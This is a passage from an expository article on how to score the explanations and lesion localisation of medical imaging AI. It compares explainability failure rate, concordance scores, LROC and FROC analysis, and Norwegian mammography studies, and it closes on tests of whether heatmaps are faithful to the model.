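For each box the radiologist had drawn, the software looked for the nearest overlapping box among the program's three most probable ones. Any overlap counted as a match, and the match was perfect if one box lay entirely inside the other. But every box the radiologist had drawn needed a match, so a heatmap that covered only one of two consolidations went to the radiologist for review.

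The group made this choice because an average Dice score or IoU can hide individual failures, and an audit needs a verdict on each case. But M.CheXNeXt does not produce boxes, so they drew one around each heatmap, large enough to cover it completely. One stray bright spot in a corner can therefore stretch the box across the chest.

A large box is almost certain to match. Take again a 320-pixel radiograph with a 90-pixel box around the consolidation and a 220-pixel box around the heatmap. If both were placed at random, they would overlap 99% of the time, compared with 40% for two 90-pixel boxes. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) discusses this problem and notes that other fields have a standard remedy, which is to subtract the score expected by chance and rescale:

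corrected score = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If the expected pass rate is 99%, a program that passes on 99% of films gets a corrected score of zero. According to the paper, this correction is not standard in medical imaging.

Other researchers require more overlap. *VinDr-CXR-VQA* (2025), a collection of questions and answers about chest radiographs, uses a minimum IoU of 0.3 and describes it as clinically meaningful. Under that rule, a box that encloses the radiologist's box can be at most 3.3 times as large. *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (2025) includes a much stricter measure that requires an IoU of at least 0.5 for every finding and allows no missing or extra boxes. The median class-activation box that Qiu measured was 5.92 times the area of the radiologist's, so it would fail both rules however well centred it was. A strict rule therefore fails many heatmaps only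 because they are coarse, but the any-overlap rule passes many that are uninformative. The second test could make a strict rule workable, because the expert could excuse heatmaps that are centred correctly but too broad, though the expert would then have more films to read.

It is hard to know which program the matching rule favoured, because drawing boxes around whole heatmaps helped the classifier, while the detector could produce up to three separate boxes.

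The choice of programs probably mattered more. Developers train object detectors on boxes, so a detector should match a radiologist's box better than a classifier trained without them. The detector's boxes also may not explain its diagnoses. Venugopal and colleagues describe two pipelines, one that uses five networks to locate dense areas and another that classifies the film as pneumonia or not. If the second pipeline made the diagnosis, the boxes show what other networks found. A vendor could likewise attach a good detector to a classifier that relies on chest drains and report an EFR near zero.

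### Four outcomes instead of one ratio

Most researchers who score both diagnoses and explanations report two separate averages, which don't show how often both were right for the same image. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) reports accuracy on 1,500 radiographs alongside the share of each heatmap's total brightness that falls inside the annotation. *More Than Just a Heatmap* (Muhammad and Bendechache, 2025) reports accuracy alongside XAlign, a score that also penalizes scattered heatmaps.

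EFR covers only true positives, so it would exclude cases in which a model attends to the right region but gives the wrong answer. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), written by the developers of a commercial system that drafts radiology reports, gives results for one set of chest radiographs. The system attended to the correct region in 90.2% of cases but answered correctly in only 61.2%. The share with both right is therefore between 51.4% and 61.2%, and at least 29% had the right region and the wrong answer. The developers compare this to a radiologist who looks at the right place and draws the wrong conclusion.

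In *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022) count every combination of correct or incorrect prediction and reasonable or unreasonable heatmap in what they call a reasonability matrix. Their network had a non-medical task, telling men from women in everyday photographs. A heatmap counted as reasonable only if annotators judged that the highlighted area contained the details needed to decide and no unnecessary ones, such as a bicycle. The second condition, which the EFR procedure lacks, stops a heatmap from passing by covering everything.

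The researchers applied the matrix to 750 test photographs, first with a baseline network and then with one that they had also trained on 295 corrected heatmaps.

| | Baseline network | Network trained on corrected heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, reasonable heatmap | 306 | 518 |
| Right answer, unreasonable heatmap | 310 | 104 |
| Wrong answer, reasonable heatmap | 33 | 94 |
| Wrong answer, unreasonable heatmap | 101 | 34 |
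| Accuracy | 82.1% | 82.9% |
| Share right on both counts | 40.8% | 69.1% |

The two networks are almost equally accurate, but the share of cases with both a correct diagnosis and a reasonable heatmap differs by 28 percentage points. The third row shows that when the baseline network was wrong, its heatmap was reasonable in 33 of 134 cases (25%). For the other network the figure was 94 of 128 (73%), not far below the 83% for its correct answers. Its heatmaps looked better, but a user could learn less from them about whether to believe a particular answer. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) found something similar for written explanations of how persuasive an image is. After training that improved the explanations, 74% to 81% of incorrect predictions still came with a valid explanation.

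The four cells also show how the various joint scores relate to each other. Let *r* be 1 when the answer for a case is right and 0 when it is wrong, let *s* be 1 when the explanation fits and 0 when it doesn't, and let *n* be the number of cases. *Benchmarking Answer-Grounding Consistency in Remote Sensing Visual Question Answering* (2026), which tests models on questions about images taken from above, defines two scores:

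support among correct answers = Σ r·s / Σ r

joint success = Σ r·s / n

If all the cases are diseased and no expert excuses any heatmap, the first is 1 − EFR. The second is the correct-localisation fraction, the share of all diseased studies that are both flagged and located correctly. Gao and colleagues' measure, the share right on both counts, has the same form as joint success but uses human judgment instead of a box.

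### A score for tumour patches

Oh and colleagues, whose infrared networks had learned almost nothing from the shape of the tissue, used a different kind of score to check whether those networks located prostate tumours. They divided slides into patches of 256 by 256 pixels and made a heatmap for every patch that contained tumour. They kept only the brightest few per cent of each heatmap and recorded whether any of it touched the tumour. The concordance score is the share of tumour patches that pass, averaged over cut-offs from the top 0% to the top 10%:

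CS = average over *q* of (tumour patches whose brightest *q*% touches tumour / all tumour patches)

The researchers counted any overlap here too, because a network can correctly classify a patch as tumorous by recognising just one tumorous part. The infrared networks scored lower than those trained on stained tissue.

The score includes patches that the network classified wrongly, because Oh and colleagues consider it a fault to rely on tumour-free regions whether or not the answer is right. It adds together two of the four cells, the right and wrong answers that have a fitting explanation. It therefore measures localisation in diseased cases, and accuracy has to be reported with it to show how well the network diagnoses.

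### How easily each score can be inflated

To compare the weaknesses, suppose a classifier flags 80 of 100 radiographs that show consolidation. The heatmap overlaps the radiologist's box in 60 of the flagged films and in 5 of the 20 missed ones. An expert excuses 8 of the 20 flagged films without overlap, leaving 12 explainability failures. For simplicity, assume that the brightest tenth of each heatmap touches the consolidation in the same 65 films.

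None of the following three changes improves the classifier. In the first, a faint halo surrounds every heatmap, so a box drawn around the heatmap and its halo covers the whole film. In the second, the developer raises the threshold until the classifier flags only 20 films, all with overlapping heatmaps. In the third, the expert excuses every heatmap.

| Score | Original | Halo | Only 20 flagged | Generous expert |
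|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFR (lower is better) | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Flagged without a failure | 68% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Joint success, any overlap | 60% | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| Concordance score | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

EFR is perfect in all three cases. Dividing by all diseased films instead of true positives fixes the problem of few detections. Leaving out the expert prevents overly generous judgments, but a heatmap on a blocked vessel then counts as a failure again. A minimum IoU would rule out the halo, but it would also fail many heatmaps whose only fault is being coarse.

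The concordance score doesn't change because it always keeps a fixed share of the pixels and never uses the diagnosis, so a classifier that flagged nobody would still score 65%. Scattered bright pixels can also inflate the score. The brightest 1% of a 256-by-256-pixel patch is 655 pixels. If they were spread evenly, they would lie 10 pixels apart, and any tumour region much wider than that would contain one. The smooth heatmaps that Oh and colleagues used cannot produce this pattern, but a noisy map of pixel gradients could come close.

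Measures based on the heatmap's brightness have complementary weaknesses. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) uses the share of total brightness inside the annotation because it penalises diffuse heatmaps. A uniform heatmap would score only 7.9% on a 90-by-90-pixel box in a 320-by-320-pixel film. But a single bright dot inside the box scores 100%, even if the consolidation extends far beyond the dot. Annotation coverage, which the same paper also reports, requires only that the heatmap highlight some part of the finding. In *Learning from the Right Regions*, highlighting 1% of the pixels in the box is enough, which in this example is a 9-by-9-pixel patch. A heatmap that is bright everywhere gets the maximum coverage score, so the two measures are useful only together.

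None of the scores in the table accounts for healthy patients. In the New Delhi experiment, 454 of the 611 films had no consolidation, so they could not affect either program's EFR. In the invented example, a developer could raise joint success to 65% by lowering the threshold until the classifier flagged everyone. Evaluations therefore also need to report specificity or a localisation ROC curve, which plots correctly located detections against false positives at every threshold.

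Lenient judgments by experts are also a practical problem. For *PulmoX-Net*, a classifier of chest radiographs, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps from correctly classified images. They judged that 95 corresponded completely or partly to the expected region, but noted visible attention to artefacts in 9. At least 4 heatmaps must therefore have matched the expected region at least partly while also showing attention to artefacts. The failure rate is 5% if partial correspondence is enough to pass, and between 9% and 14% if attention to an artefact also counts as a failure.

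The EFR procedure encourages this kind of generosity because the expert knows that the diagnosis is correct and has to look for a reason why the heatmap might support it. In a film with consolidation, the expert could interpret a bright patch over the windpipe as a check for displacement, whether or not the windpipe has moved. Having several judges helps. Gao and colleagues took a majority vote of three annotators, whose chance-corrected pairwise agreement was between 0.75 and 0.80. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), three radiologists rated the correctness of explanations for chest radiographs on a seven-point scale, separately from whether the AI's advice was right. Evaluators could also include heatmaps from other patients' films without telling the expert, and count how many the expert accepts.

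### Joint scores without a heatmap

Two recent studies of vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, avoid these judgments by changing the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) used 452 cases in which a radiologist had drawn a box around the finding. They blacked out the box and measured the share of correct answers that changed, which they call the causal grounding rate. Like 1 − EFR, this rate uses only correct answers, so a model that detects few findings can still score high. Mistral-Small-4-119B had the highest rate, 40%, but recognised the finding in only 25 of the 452 cases. Its ten changed answers give a joint share of 2% of all cases. MedGemma-1.5-4B had a rate of 33.5% on 373 correct answers, a joint share of about 28%.

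Lotfinia and colleagues guarded against this kind of error by also blacking out an area of the same size elsewhere. That changed 12 of Mistral's 25 answers, more than hiding the finding did, which suggests its answers were unstable whichever area was hidden. For MedGemma, hiding the finding changed 33.5% of correct answers and hiding the other area changed 15.3%. The difference of 18.2 percentage points is a better estimate than 33.5% of how often the answer depended on the marked region.

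A low rate is harder to interpret. Among the systems that used the image, a simple classifier built on the features of an image-only network had the lowest rate, 6.3%. Yet it also had the highest balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity), and its answers followed the label most closely when the researchers substituted another patient's film. It may have used signs of disease outside the box, or a shortcut. A rule that credited only answers that change when the box is hidden would reject almost all of this classifier's correct answers.

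Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, used software to fill in the lesion with realistic tissue instead of a black box. As a control, they filled in an area of the same shape elsewhere in the image. Their evidence sensitivity gap is

ESG = share of erased images answered "absent" − share of control images answered "absent"

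where a request to refer the case also counts as "absent". A model that always gives the same answer scores zero, as does one that answers "absent" whenever it detects editing. Nine commercial models recognised the finding in 83% to 89% of the original images, but still reported it in 41% to 62% of those from which it had been erased. Erasure can leave traces, so specialists examined 36 of the erased images and accepted 20. The commercial models still reported the finding in 43% of those.

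Training can inflate even this score. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on edited images of the same kind, and its ESG was 0.76, compared with 0.27 to 0.47 for the commercial models. They then tested it on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy images. Each pair came from one patient, and only one of the two images showed a polyp. The model's gap on these pairs was 0.24, no better than before training.

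### The case for keeping the ratio

Most of these objections apply to using EFR alone to rank programs. Venugopal and colleagues did use it that way, but they also proposed it as an addition to the usual metrics. Readers with both sensitivity and EFR can combine them to calculate the joint share, and a developer who lowers EFR by flagging fewer patients will also lower sensitivity.

Defenders can also point out that accepting any overlap, drawing boxes around whole heatmaps and letting an expert excuse the remaining mismatches can only lower EFR. Under these lenient rules, M.CheXNeXt still had 16 failures, in which the heatmap left at least one consolidation unmatched and the radiologist could find no justification. A high EFR is therefore hard to attribute to strict marking, though a low one is only weak evidence that a program is sound.

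One source of error does work in the opposite direction, because a heatmap can misrepresent a classifier that used the right evidence. Coarse resolution is less likely to explain a misplaced highlight for a consolidation than for a small nodule, but guided Grad-CAM may still have failed to show what the network's output depended on. The experiment did not test this. A test would involve covering the highlighted region and then the consolidation in each of the 16 films to see which changes the score.

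## The view that finding the location should be part of the diagnostic task

Developers add a heatmap to a classifier that already works without one, so when the map marks the wrong place, the diagnosis may still be sound. An older tradition in radiology avoids this ambiguity by making the location part of the answer. The reader, whether a radiologist or a program, has to report the finding and mark where it is, and gets no credit if the location is wrong.

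The view that finding the location should be part of the diagnostic task grew out of tests of human readers. An ordinary ROC curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy studies flagged at each threshold, and the AUROC is the area under it. Metz, Starr and Lusted (1976), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Detection Performance in Medicine*, pointed out that a reader can be credited with a true positive after missing the lesion and mistaking noise or normal anatomy elsewhere in the film for it. The same can happen when a classifier is scored against study-level labels.

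### Localisation ROC and free-response ROC

Metz and colleagues' remedy was to define a true positive more strictly. The localisation ROC (LROC) curve plots the share of diseased films that the reader flags and in which they correctly locate the lesion, against the share of healthy films that they flag. *The FROC paradigm and visual search*, a chapter of an online textbook by the imaging physicist Dev Chakraborty, describes the procedure. The reader gives each film one rating for confidence that it contains a lesion, then marks the most suspicious spot, even if nothing looks suspicious.

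Here is an invented example, in which a reader rates 100 films with one lung nodule each and 100 films with none, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Ratings counted as positive | Healthy films flagged | Diseased films flagged (ROC) | Diseased films flagged, with the nodule marked (LROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 3 to 5 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

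If ratings of 4 and 5 count as positive, the reader's ROC point is (0.10, 0.70) and the LROC point is (0.10, 0.58). In 12 of the 70 films that ordinary ROC analysis counts as successes, the reader marked something other than the nodule. The ROC curve must end at (1, 1), because a reader who flags every film catches every case, but this LROC curve ends at a height of 0.70, because 30 of the 100 marks on diseased films miss the nodule. The LROC curve plots the correct-localisation fraction at each threshold against the false-positive rate, which that fraction doesn't include.

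LROC analysis allows one mark per film, but a patient may have several lesions. Free-response ROC (FROC) analysis lets readers make as many marks as they like and rate each one. The name comes from a 1961 hearing experiment in which listeners pressed a button whenever they thought they heard a tone in noise, without knowing how many tones to expect. *The FROC paradigm*, an earlier version of Chakraborty's chapter, describes how Bunch and colleagues brought the method to radiology in the 1970s. They drilled small holes at random places in Teflon sheets, X-rayed the sheets under a plastic block that made the holes harder to see, and asked observers to mark and rate every hole they could find. A mark counted as correct if it was within about a millimetre of a hole.

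The FROC curve plots two fractions as the threshold varies:

lesion localisation fraction = correct marks / all lesions

non-lesion localisation fraction = wrong marks / all films

Suppose 200 films contain 130 nodules, and a reader makes 150 marks above some threshold, 78 of them on nodules and 72 of them wrong. The first fraction is 78/130 = 0.60 and the second is 72/200 = 0.36. The second can exceed 1 because a reader can make several wrong marks on one film. In *The FROC should not be used to measure performance*, another chapter of the textbook, Chakraborty advises against using the area under this curve as a score, because the area can also exceed 1 and does not always rise when ordinary ROC performance does.

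Another version uses the share of cases with at least one wrong mark above the threshold as the horizontal axis, so neither axis can exceed 1. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* (2021) used a weighted form of this version to compare a neural network with human readers. The weights of each patient's nodules add up to 1, so a patient with ten nodules counts no more than a patient with one.

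All these methods need a rule for how close a mark must be to count as correct. Chakraborty regards this as a clinical decision and advises against a rigid definition, but suggests accepting a mark for a round nodule if it lies within one diameter of the nodule's centre. For a 10-millimetre nodule, that allows an error of up to 10 millimetres. Many coarse class activation maps would fail this test even when the classifier had responded to the nodule.

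### Predicting one curve from the other

If researchers could always predict the LROC curve from the ROC curve, they would not need to collect locations. In *Visual detection and localization of radiographic images*, Starr, Metz and colleagues (1975) proposed a model for making this prediction. They confirmed the model's predictions in an experiment in which readers had to say which quarter of the image contained the signal.

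Metz, Starr and Lusted (1975), in *Observer Performance in Detecting Multiple Radiographic Signals*, set out the assumptions of a companion model for films with several lesions. They divide the film into many small regions of equal size, assume that the reader examines each one independently, and combine the regional decisions into an answer for the whole film. They also assume that the lesion-free regions of a diseased film are as likely to mislead the reader as the same regions of a healthy film. If the reader also marks the most suspicious region, these assumptions imply a simple relation between the two areas.

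For a pair of films, one diseased and one healthy, L is the level of suspicion for the lesion, B is the highest level for anything else in the diseased film, and H is the highest level for anything in the healthy film.

1. The healthy film gets the higher rating only if H is the largest of the three, so H is the largest with probability 1 − AUROC.
2. B and H come from equally misleading backgrounds, so B is the largest just as often.
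3. In the remaining cases L is the largest, which means that the diseased film gets the higher rating and the reader's mark is on the lesion. The area under the LROC curve is the probability of this outcome:

LROC area = 1 − 2(1 − AUROC) = 2 × AUROC − 1

An AUROC of 0.90 therefore implies an LROC area of 0.80, and 0.75 implies 0.50. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and an LROC area of 0, since a guess almost never lands on a small lesion. If the reader only has to name the correct quarter of the film, guesses succeed more often and the curve is higher. The same assumptions also give the whole curve. With *x* for the share of healthy films flagged,

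LROC(x) = ROC(x) − ∫₀ˣ [1 − ROC(u)] / (1 − u) du

where the integral is the share of diseased films that the reader flags because of something other than the lesion.

Metz and colleagues tested the companion model with three radiologists and three medical physicists, who looked for images of 2-millimetre plastic beads in 120 radiographs. The predictions matched the results well, although the group judged this by eye because they knew of no suitable statistical test. But the radiographs showed no anatomy, only the grainy noise of the film. Nothing in the background could be related to the presence of a bead, so the third assumption was bound to hold.

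A shortcut breaks that assumption. In the invented example of two pneumothorax classifiers, the one that responded only to chest drains had an AUROC of 0.875, which predicts an LROC area of 0.75. Its true LROC area would be close to zero if a mark on the drain counted as a miss, because drains are part of the background and are far more common in the diseased films. A measured LROC area well below 2 × AUROC − 1 may therefore indicate a shortcut, but it could also mean that the program marks locations badly or that the evaluator's rule for a correct mark is too strict.

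### Whether to score the location

In *Counterpoint to "Performance Assessment of Diagnostic Systems Under the FROC Paradigm"* (2009), a reply to two critics, Gur and Rockette, Chakraborty argued for scoring location. If a radiologist recalls a woman because of normal tissue and overlooks her cancer, the recall counts as a success in ROC analysis, but she may have a biopsy in the wrong place while the cancer continues to grow. Screening programmes also require radiologists to record where they saw something, for use by the colleague who does the follow-up examination.

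The location can also change how likely disease is. Chakraborty cites a 1990 analysis by Black and Dwyer in which cancer was more likely to have spread to the chest lymph nodes low on the right side of the windpipe than to those low on the left. A positive reading on the right should therefore leave a doctor more confident than one on the left, but an evaluation that ignores location assigns both the same probability.

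Chakraborty also argues on statistical grounds that ROC analysis hides differences between readers, because it counts lucky successes, in which a reader flags a diseased film but marks the wrong place, together with real ones. Suppose an expert flags 80% of diseased films and a novice flags 74%, but the expert marks the lesion correctly in 76% and the novice in only 56%. If each reads separate films, a study would need about 770 diseased films per reader to have an 80% chance of detecting the six-point difference, and about 85 to detect the twenty-point one. The reduction in films is large only when the readers differ mainly in where they mark the lesion. Chakraborty (2002), in *Comparison of free-response and ROC analyses in modality comparison studies*, had already named wrong locations as the probable main reason why free-response analysis detects differences that ROC analysis misses.

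The critics replied that this advantage can be irrelevant. According to *Performance assessments of diagnostic systems under the FROC paradigm*, a later paper in the exchange, statistical power is a reason to choose a method only if the method answers the study's question. In breast screening, the immediate decision is whether to recall the woman. If a radiologist recalls her for the wrong spot, the follow-up imaging may still find the cancer, so an evaluation of recall decisions could reasonably count that as a success. A wrong location could not reasonably count as a success if a surgeon were going to operate there.

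Chakraborty, who has worked on free-response methods since about 1984 and declares an interest in them, concedes that ROC analysis is the right method for a disease such as diffuse pulmonary fibrosis, in which scarring spreads through the lungs and there is no single place to mark. Chakraborty also agrees that researchers have not settled how close a mark must be, or how to weight several lesions when some matter more than others. But Chakraborty does not accept that ROC analysis is the more clinically relevant method for screening. Early ROC studies of computer-aided detection in mammography were promising, but some large trials did not confirm the expected benefit, so a good ROC result does not guarantee clinical benefit either.

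Both sides can be right about different studies, and an evaluator of AI can report both kinds of score. *Development and validation of a deep learning model* (2022) reports FROC curves for the boxes that a program draws around suspected breast cancers, and a partial area under the ROC curve for whole images. Researchers still use LROC analysis when observers must search for a lesion, as in *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task* (2026).

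### AI marks on Norwegian mammograms

BreastScreen Norway, a national screening programme, has provided some of the most detailed evidence on whether commercial AI marks cancers in the right place. It invites women aged 50 to 69 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every two years, with two views of each breast. In *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2024) reviewed the marks made by Transpara, a commercial program that scores each examination from 1 to 10. Transpara had given the top score to 880 of 949 cancers that radiologists found at screening and to 122 of 305 interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening result and before the next round is due.

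Four radiologists compared the program's marks with later diagnostic images for a random sample of the first group and nearly all of the second.

| Cancers with the top score | Marked correctly in at least one view | Marked correctly in both views |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 126 of 126 (100%) | 100 of 126 (79%) |
| Interval cancers | 93 of 120 (78%) | 26 of 120 (22%) |

Requiring the right location makes almost no difference to the program's sensitivity for cancers found at screening, but it lowers sensitivity for interval cancers from the 40% (122 of 305) that ROC analysis would give to 30% (93 of 305).

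The radiologists also looked for signs of cancer on the original screening mammograms. Of the 27 interval cancers that the program marked in the wrong place, 19 had no visible abnormality at the site of the later cancer and seven had only vague signs that would probably not have led to a recall. None had an obvious sign. The median time from screening to diagnosis was 428 days, so some of these tumours may have been absent or too small to see at screening, in which case neither the program nor a radiologist could have marked them except by luck.

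Coincidence could explain most of these women's top scores. Koch and colleagues estimate that recalling every woman with the top score would raise the recall rate to roughly two to four times its current level of about 3%, which suggests that about 6 to 13% of all screened women get that score. If women whose interval cancers were invisible at screening got the top score at the same rate, because of something harmless elsewhere in the breast, they would account for at most 20 to 39 of the 305. The 27 wrong marks are within that range. In these cases the program was right about the woman for no good reason, which can only be discovered by checking the location it marked.

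Some of the 93 correct marks may also have been correct by chance. Most were correct in only one view, and for 37 of the 93, the radiologists judged the screening mammogram negative at the cancer site even though they knew where the cancer was. In those 37, the program may have detected something too faint for people to see, or its mark may have landed there by chance. The radiologists could also see the program's marks while judging them, which might have made them more willing to accept a near miss.

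Later reviews used mammograms from another Norwegian county and two other models, the commercial Lunit INSIGHT MMG and one developed at the Norwegian Computing Center. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, examined 120 cancers found at screening. Both models marked the wrong place in the same one case. Lunit's program marked 115 cancers correctly in both views, and the other model marked 118. These results are better than Transpara's, but the samples are not comparable because both models had ranked all 120 cancers in the top 5% of all examinations.

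The same review included 120 women whom both models also ranked in the top 5% but who remained free of cancer for six years. In about 70% of these women, the models marked only calcifications (small deposits of calcium), compared with 25% of the cancers. The models never marked a spiculated mass (a lump with spiky edges) in these women, although it was the most common sign among the cancers. The models' false alarms therefore had a recognisable pattern, which radiologists can use to judge a mark. The pattern could be found only because the models report locations.

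Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, traced the marks back through earlier mammograms of 61 women with cancer found at screening. Each woman's two previous mammograms had both scored in the top 10% on at least one of the models.

| Correct in at least one view | Four years before diagnosis | Two years before | At diagnosis |
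|---|---|---|---|
| Lunit INSIGHT MMG | 26 of 43 (60%) | 35 of 43 (81%) | 42 of 43 (98%) |
| Norwegian Computing Center model | 27 of 47 (57%) | 35 of 47 (74%) | 44 of 47 (94%) |

Whenever a mark on an earlier mammogram missed the site of the later cancer, the radiologists saw nothing there either. The marks became more accurate as the tumours became visible, as one would expect if the models respond to the tumours themselves. If the models relied on a general feature of the woman, such as dense breast tissue, there would be no reason to expect this improvement.

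### A classifier that adds up its evidence by location

Programs that mark lesions on mammograms show that high accuracy and good localisation can go together. Developers can also build a classifier that must assign its evidence to places even though it learns only from study-level labels. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, did this for chest radiographs:

1. The software cuts a 512-by-512-pixel radiograph into 64 square patches, each 64 pixels wide.
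2. A standard network, EfficientNetV2-S, looks at one patch at a time and gives it a score *z_i* for each finding. Positive scores count as evidence for the finding and negative scores as evidence against it.
3. The software averages the 64 scores and converts the average into a probability with the sigmoid function σ:

Z = (1/64) Σ z_i, ŷ = σ(Z)

The patch scores form the heatmap. A patch's score depends only on the pixels in that patch, unlike the value of a cell in a class activation map, and everything that affects the diagnosis appears in the map. But simple averaging makes small findings harder to detect. If 63 patches each score −0.1, the 64th patch, which contains the nodule, must score above 6.3 to bring the probability over one half.

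Wienholt and colleagues trained MedicalPatchNet on 223,414 radiographs from the CheXpert collection and compared it with an ordinary EfficientNetV2-S that processed the whole image. On test images where radiologists had outlined ten findings, the mean AUROC was 0.907 for MedicalPatchNet and 0.908 for the ordinary network. Over all 14 CheXpert labels the gap was slightly larger, 0.902 against 0.911. It was largest for pneumonia, perhaps because recognising pneumonia requires a larger area than one patch.

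To test localisation, the team compared two versions of MedicalPatchNet's heatmap with maps from the ordinary network. One version used the raw patch scores, and the other used those scores multiplied by the predicted probability of the finding.

| | Raw patch scores | Scaled patch scores | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ (a variant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.485 | 0.471 | 0.376 | 0.325 |
| Mean IoU, including false alarms and missed findings | 0.056 | 0.069 | 0.052 | 0.054 |
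| Mean IoU, true positives only | 0.164 | 0.168 | 0.227 | 0.238 |

MedicalPatchNet's highest point was inside the outline more often than Grad-CAM's, although a radiologist reached a hit rate of 0.814. The largest improvement was for pneumothorax, where the hit rate was 0.794 with raw patch scores and 0.195 with Grad-CAM. However, there were so few pneumothorax cases that the 95% interval for the 0.794 figure runs from 0.5 to 1.

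The methods rank differently in the two IoU rows. When a finding was present and the map highlighted something, the ordinary network's maps overlapped the outline more. MedicalPatchNet scored higher only when the average also included images that count as zero, where the map highlighted an absent finding or highlighted nothing for a present one. Scaling probably helps here because it fades the map when the classifier assigns the finding a low probability.

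Wienholt and colleagues report accuracy and localisation separately, so the exact fraction of cases in which MedicalPatchNet both flagged and located the finding is unknown. Its mean sensitivity of 0.825 and hit rate of 0.485 imply a range of roughly 31 to 49%. An evaluator who required the location would therefore rate the classifier much lower than one who considered only its AUROC of 0.907.

The design also does not prevent shortcuts. MedicalPatchNet and the ordinary network both wrongly diagnosed pneumothorax in one film where all the heatmaps highlighted a chest tube, and MedicalPatchNet's traced it most clearly. A shortcut that affects the whole image, such as the contrast typical of one manufacturer's scanner, would appear in all the patches and be hard to recognise. The map cannot show what the network responded to within a patch.

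### Whether a correct location explains anything

Wienholt and colleagues themselves warn against judging explanations by localisation alone. They imagine a collection of radiographs in which every film with a fracture is marked "R" and every film without one is marked "L", and a classifier that relies only on the letters. One heatmap method correctly highlights the letter, while another highlights bones at random and sometimes hits the fracture. The random method would get the higher localisation score, although it reveals nothing about the classifier.

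The objection applies to detectors too. A network learns where to draw its boxes, so they need explaining as much as the diagnosis does. It might learn that trapped air usually lies near the tip of a chest drain and draw its box there, which would often be correct in treated patients but useless in untreated ones. A correct box alone cannot rule out this shortcut, although networks don't necessarily learn it. The ones that Li and colleagues trained to outline pneumothoraces did no better when a tube was present.

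Supporters of location scoring can accept all of this, because they treat the location as an answer to be marked right or wrong. Metz and colleagues stated that it does not matter to their method how an observer becomes confident that a lesion is present. A radiologist's mark does not explain the reasoning behind it either, but colleagues still depend on it. Chakraborty argues that whoever examines the patient next needs to know which breast to look at and where. If a program marked the wrong place for a biopsy, an accurate account of how it reached its diagnosis would not help.

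## The view that a heatmap must first be shown to reflect the model

A heatmap is meant to show what the classifier's output depends on, unlike a mark that reports a lesion's location. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) describe a faithful explanation as one that identifies every image region that substantially influences the output, and no others. Researchers who take this view want evidence that a heatmap is faithful before anyone compares it with a radiologist's outline.

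Wienholt and colleagues' example of fracture films marked with letters shows why a heatmap must first be shown to reflect the model. A shortcut usually lies outside the finding, so a faithful map of a classifier that relies on one misses the reference annotation. An unfaithful map may often overlap the annotation because it highlights conspicuous structures regardless of what the classifier does. An overlap score then ranks the unfaithful map higher, and the shortcut goes unnoticed.

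### Four combinations of model and map

Call a classifier sound if it responds to the finding or to another legitimate sign of the disease.

| | Faithful map | Unfaithful map |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound model** | Overlap is usually high, and the evaluator rightly approves | Overlap may be low, so a good classifier looks bad |
| **Unsound model** | Overlap is usually low, so the map gets a poor score for revealing the fault | Overlap may be high, so the fault stays hidden |

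How much an overlap score reveals about a classifier depends on how often the maps are faithful. Suppose 70 of 100 classifiers are sound. If every map is faithful and every shortcut lies outside the finding, the score perfectly separates sound classifiers from unsound ones. If the maps are unrelated to the classifiers but still land on the finding 40% of the time, 28 sound classifiers and 12 unsound ones get a hit. The share of sound classifiers among the hits is then 70%, the same as in the whole group. If 60% of the maps are faithful and the rest are unrelated to the classifiers, about 92% of classifiers with a hit are sound, compared with 40% of those with a miss. Overlap can therefore be useful even when some maps are unfaithful, but nobody can know how useful without measuring faithfulness.

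Chapagai and colleagues faced this ambiguity with their vision transformer. On Stanford films, Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the outline for 36.8% of all annotated findings but only 15.1% of those the transformer had flagged. For DenseNet-121, the figure rose from 54.1% to 68.7%, as expected if correct flags depend on the lesion. They concluded that Grad-CAM explains the transformer poorly, and relied on LIME and SHAP for it instead. But the transformer's low figure could also mean that it bases its correct flags on something outside the lesion.

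*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar puzzle in a network trained to tell apart three types of brain tumour on 3,064 MRI slices. The network classified 94.9% of pituitary tumours correctly, but Grad-CAM's highest point was inside the tumour in only 7.1% of them. Other researchers had shown that features outside the tumour, including which slice someone chose to represent the patient, can predict the tumour type in this collection. Grad-CAM may therefore have been faithful to a network that used such features, or it may have misrepresented a network that used the tumour. Akter and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their results.

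### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a minimum requirement. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a heatmap that shows what it learned should change when someone destroys them. The test works as follows:

1. Make a heatmap from the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and make the heatmap again for the same image.
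3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until no learned weights remain.
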